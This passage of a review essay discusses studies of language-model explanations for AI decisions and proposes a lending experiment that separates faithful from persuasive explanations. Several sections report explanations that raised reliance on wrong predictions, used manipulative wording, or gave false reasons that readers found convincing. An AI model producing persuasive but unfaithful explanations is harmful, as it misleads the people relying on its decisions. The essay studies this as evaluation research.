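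The preprint also lists the same averages for soundness and causability in the pizza case as in the loan case, for both groups, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The numbers seem to belong to the loans, because averaging them with the loan completeness ratings gives 4.04 and 3.62, almost exactly the reported fidelity scores of 4.05 and 3.62. The same calculation for pizzas gives 4.32 and 3.66, but the reported scores are 4.44 and 3.86. The overall pizza scores may still be right, but it is impossible to tell how much soundness and causability each contributed to the difference.

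*Explanatory Capabilities of Large Language Models in Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Kubrak et al., 2025) also tested explanations on users, adding language-model explanations to a system that recommends what to do next in a running case. The explanations helped users understand the recommendations, but they didn't fully explain the reasons behind them and didn't always help users judge whether to trust them. A causal view is meant to supply those reasons, so the same users would be good participants for a test of it.

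### Convincing readers and informing them

XAIStories, the method behind Martens and colleagues' narratives, has been tested for both readers' opinions and their understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, summarises the results. General readers found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals.

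Narratives also improved understanding. In the credit-assessment test described earlier, laypeople picked the correct summary far more often with a narrative than with a SHAP plot. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because readers can't pick the correct summary just by feeling well informed. But the test measures only how well people understand the SHAP evidence. If the SHAP values misrepresent the credit model, a clear narrative will make readers more likely to misunderstand it.

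The narratives didn't change how often readers agreed with the AI. This isn't necessarily a failure, since readers who understand a model better should agree with it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The overall rate of agreement can't show such a change.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares XAI charts alone with charts accompanied by text that a language model writes from the chart's image. It measures readers' perceived understanding and trust, and examines whether perceived understanding leads to perceived trust. If it does, a clear but wrong explanation could also increase trust. To learn whether the trust is justified, researchers have to include cases where the system or the explanation is wrong.

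### Following wrong predictions

Marusich and colleagues did include cases where the AI was wrong. They recruited 320 people online and had each predict either whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount. For each case, participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, before making their own decision. Each participant made 20 decisions after six practice rounds.

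A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The texts were similar in length and reading level, but the extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

The explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's decisions (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Readers of the neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect (p < 0.09), and the extreme style added nothing further, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing.

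Following a mostly correct AI more often should improve accuracy, unless people also follow more of its mistakes. This is what seems to have happened. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. With invented numbers for 100 predictions, of which 70 are right, the effect could look like this:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
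| Right predictions the reader follows (of 70) | 60 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions the reader follows (of 30) | 15 | 18 |
| All predictions the reader follows (of 100) | 75 | 81 |
| Correct decisions by the reader (of 100) | 60 + 15 = 75 | 63 + 12 = 75 |

In general, if the AI is right with probability a, and the explanation raises reliance on right predictions by Δ_R and on wrong ones by Δ_W, accuracy changes by

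a × Δ_R − (1 − a) × Δ_W

Bank staff who read convincing explanations could approve the model's decisions more often without making better decisions. A bank that measured only agreement or trust would count this as an improvement.

People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with the persuasive and extremely persuasive versions (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the prediction alone (30.0%) or the neutral version (31.2%), but this difference wasn't significant.

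The experiment doesn't test grounding, because GPT-4o made the predictions itself and received only the facts about each person, with no causal model or attributions. It also doesn't test whether GPT-4o's explanations matched how it had reached the predictions. But it does show that changes in readers' reliance can be a poor indicator of the quality of their decisions.

### The same facts as a story or a plain text

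Explanations based on different knowledge usually differ in content, length and style at once, as in the SAX4BPM study. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) kept the content and length nearly equal. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, starts from a causal model that researchers have reviewed. It records the facts in a list and uses that list to write two texts, a direct text and a story. The direct text states the variables, the directions of the effects and the numbers. The story gives the same information through a fictional character with a practical goal.

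Fixed rules check each text for correct names, numbers, directions and coverage, and for unsupported causal claims. Researchers then read the texts. The two versions never differ in length by more than 10%.

In an online experiment, 120 people read the direct texts and another 120 read the stories. Both groups saw the same causal graphs. The topics were how private tutoring affects test scores and how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment. Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions.

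Readers of the story answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, and readers of the direct text answered 87.9% correctly. The one planned main analysis found no reliable difference, with the odds of a correct answer 1.55 times as high for the story but a 95% interval from 0.34 to 7.10. A second method gave a ratio of 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48, which is barely significant. Because 76.7% of all participants answered every question correctly, the test had little room to show an improvement.

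The story's clearest advantage was on two questions about total effects, where accuracy was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difficulty resembles a mistake a lender could make when studying delays. If missing papers delay a decision by delaying income verification, an analyst who compares only applications with income verified on the same day will miss this delay, because the comparison holds the verification date fixed. A story that follows the events in order may make this easier to see. The result needs repeating, though, because it rests on only two questions.

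Ratings and accuracy followed different patterns. The story clearly increased readers' sense of being in the situation, from 5.22 to 5.77 out of 7. Trust was slightly lower with the story (5.57 compared with 5.73), but the difference wasn't significant. A study that measured only trust might have favoured the direct text.

In a separate study, Deng and colleagues gave 24 people free access to the graph, the direct text and the story. All 24 used the graph or its numbers for an overview, and 20 used the direct text to check a direction or a condition. The story helped several participants with unfamiliar subjects, but seven found its characters or plot distracting. When asked about an ideal explanation, 21 preferred layered or on-demand information. Bayer and colleagues' participants similarly wanted a short summary before the details.

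For a loan letter, this suggests giving a short statement of the reason, with a link to the causal details. But the experiment tested how well people understood a causal model they could assume was correct, not whether a text was faithful to a system that had made a decision.

### Explaining a recommendation from the model's own weights

The experiment in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz) comes closer to addressing that question. It uses a restaurant recommender that learns how much weight to give each of a customer's favourite restaurants when making a prediction. The explanation prompt contains three restaurants with high weights and their most relevant features, and forbids any others.

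The feature scores are exact only for an intermediate step in the network. The next step changes the size of negative scores but keeps the restaurants in the same order. The feature scores are still much closer to the decision than general facts about restaurants.

The language model first lists the restaurants and features it intends to use, so a program can compare them with the prompt. In the most elaborate version, it writes several plans and explanations, and other language-model calls, each prompted to act as a fan of one of the three restaurants, score them. With three plans and three explanations, this takes 1 + 9 + 3 + 9 = 22 calls per recommendation.

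The scores cover effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness, satisfaction, transparency and trust. The prompt requires very low scores for any unsupported restaurant or feature, which should filter out many invented reasons. But if the evidence supports two explanations, the more persuasive one has an advantage.

The randomised experiment had 1,363 participants, far more than the SAX4BPM study, so it could detect much smaller differences in ratings. The questionnaire includes the same six qualities. For transparency, participants rate whether an explanation "helps your friend to understand what the recommendation is based on". This measures their opinion, and someone could agree strongly but still be wrong about the basis for the recommendation. A direct test would be to show participants two new restaurants and ask which one the system would recommend to the same customer.

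Leng and colleagues also describe two simpler ways of writing explanations from the same evidence: a fixed template and a single call to a language model. Testing all three on readers would show how much of any improvement comes from the writing alone.

### A test that separates faithfulness from persuasion

A lender could combine the best parts of these studies. Take the scoring model that refuses every application with a grade of D or worse and ignores the past-default flag. The lender could prepare two letters to the same fictional applicant:

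- **True reason:** "Your loan grade is D, and you have a past default. The model refused your application because of the grade."
- **False reason:** "Your loan grade is D, and you have a past default. The model refused your application because of the default."

The two letters contain the same facts about the applicant and differ only in the stated reason. The lender would then write a more persuasive version of each letter without changing its facts or reason, and keep all four within 10% of each other in length.

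Each participant reads one letter, rates how convincing it is, and predicts the model's decisions on new applicants. This is the same idea as Mayne and colleagues' observer test, but with people as the observers. The new applicants have to include combinations on which the two reasons lead to different predictions:

| New applicant | Model's decision | Prediction from the true reason | Prediction from the false reason |
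|---|---|---|---|
| Grade B, past default | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Grade D, no past default | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

A further group predicts without any stated reason, to show how much people can guess from their general knowledge of lending. Suppose this group gets 50% of the predictions right and the others produce these invented results:

| Letter | How convincing (1–7) | Correct predictions |
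|---|---|---|
| True reason, plain | 4.5 | 80% |
| True reason, persuasive | 5.5 | 80% |
| False reason, plain | 4.5 | 30% |
| False reason, persuasive | 5.5 | 20% |

In this example, persuasive writing makes both reasons one point more convincing but never improves the predictions. It makes the false reason more harmful, because more readers believe it. The ratings would not help detect false reasons, since they are the same for true and false letters. Such a result is plausible, since Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

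To test grounding, the lender would replace the handwritten letters with letters from a language model. One group of prompts would contain only the SHAP table, and a second would add the causal model. A third would instead add an equal amount of true but irrelevant knowledge, such as the 36-month limit on car loans. If the irrelevant knowledge raises the ratings as much as the causal model does, readers are responding to the amount of information. If only the causal model improves readers' predictions, it has made the letters more useful for understanding the decision.

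The predictions also have to cover the same steps as the causal model. If it includes the steps before scoring, participants should predict what the whole procedure would do after a change, such as removing the past default before the grading step. The lender would then compare their answers with the result of rerunning the whole procedure, not just the scoring model.

Each condition needs many letters, for example 20, so that one unusually good or bad letter can't determine the result. The lender should send them to participants unedited, because correcting them first would hide the errors that the extra knowledge might prevent. Participants shouldn't learn the model's real decisions until the end, or they could work out its rule from the answers instead of the letters. The new cases should also be hard enough that readers don't all get nearly everything right, as many did in Deng and colleagues'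 experiment.

The lender should also test staff who review the model's decisions on cases where the decision itself is wrong. For example, a past default by someone else with the same name may have lowered the applicant's grade. A faithful explanation of the procedure would mention the default, so a clerk with the applicant's file could notice the mistake. The lender should count separately how often clerks accept correct decisions and how often they accept wrong ones.
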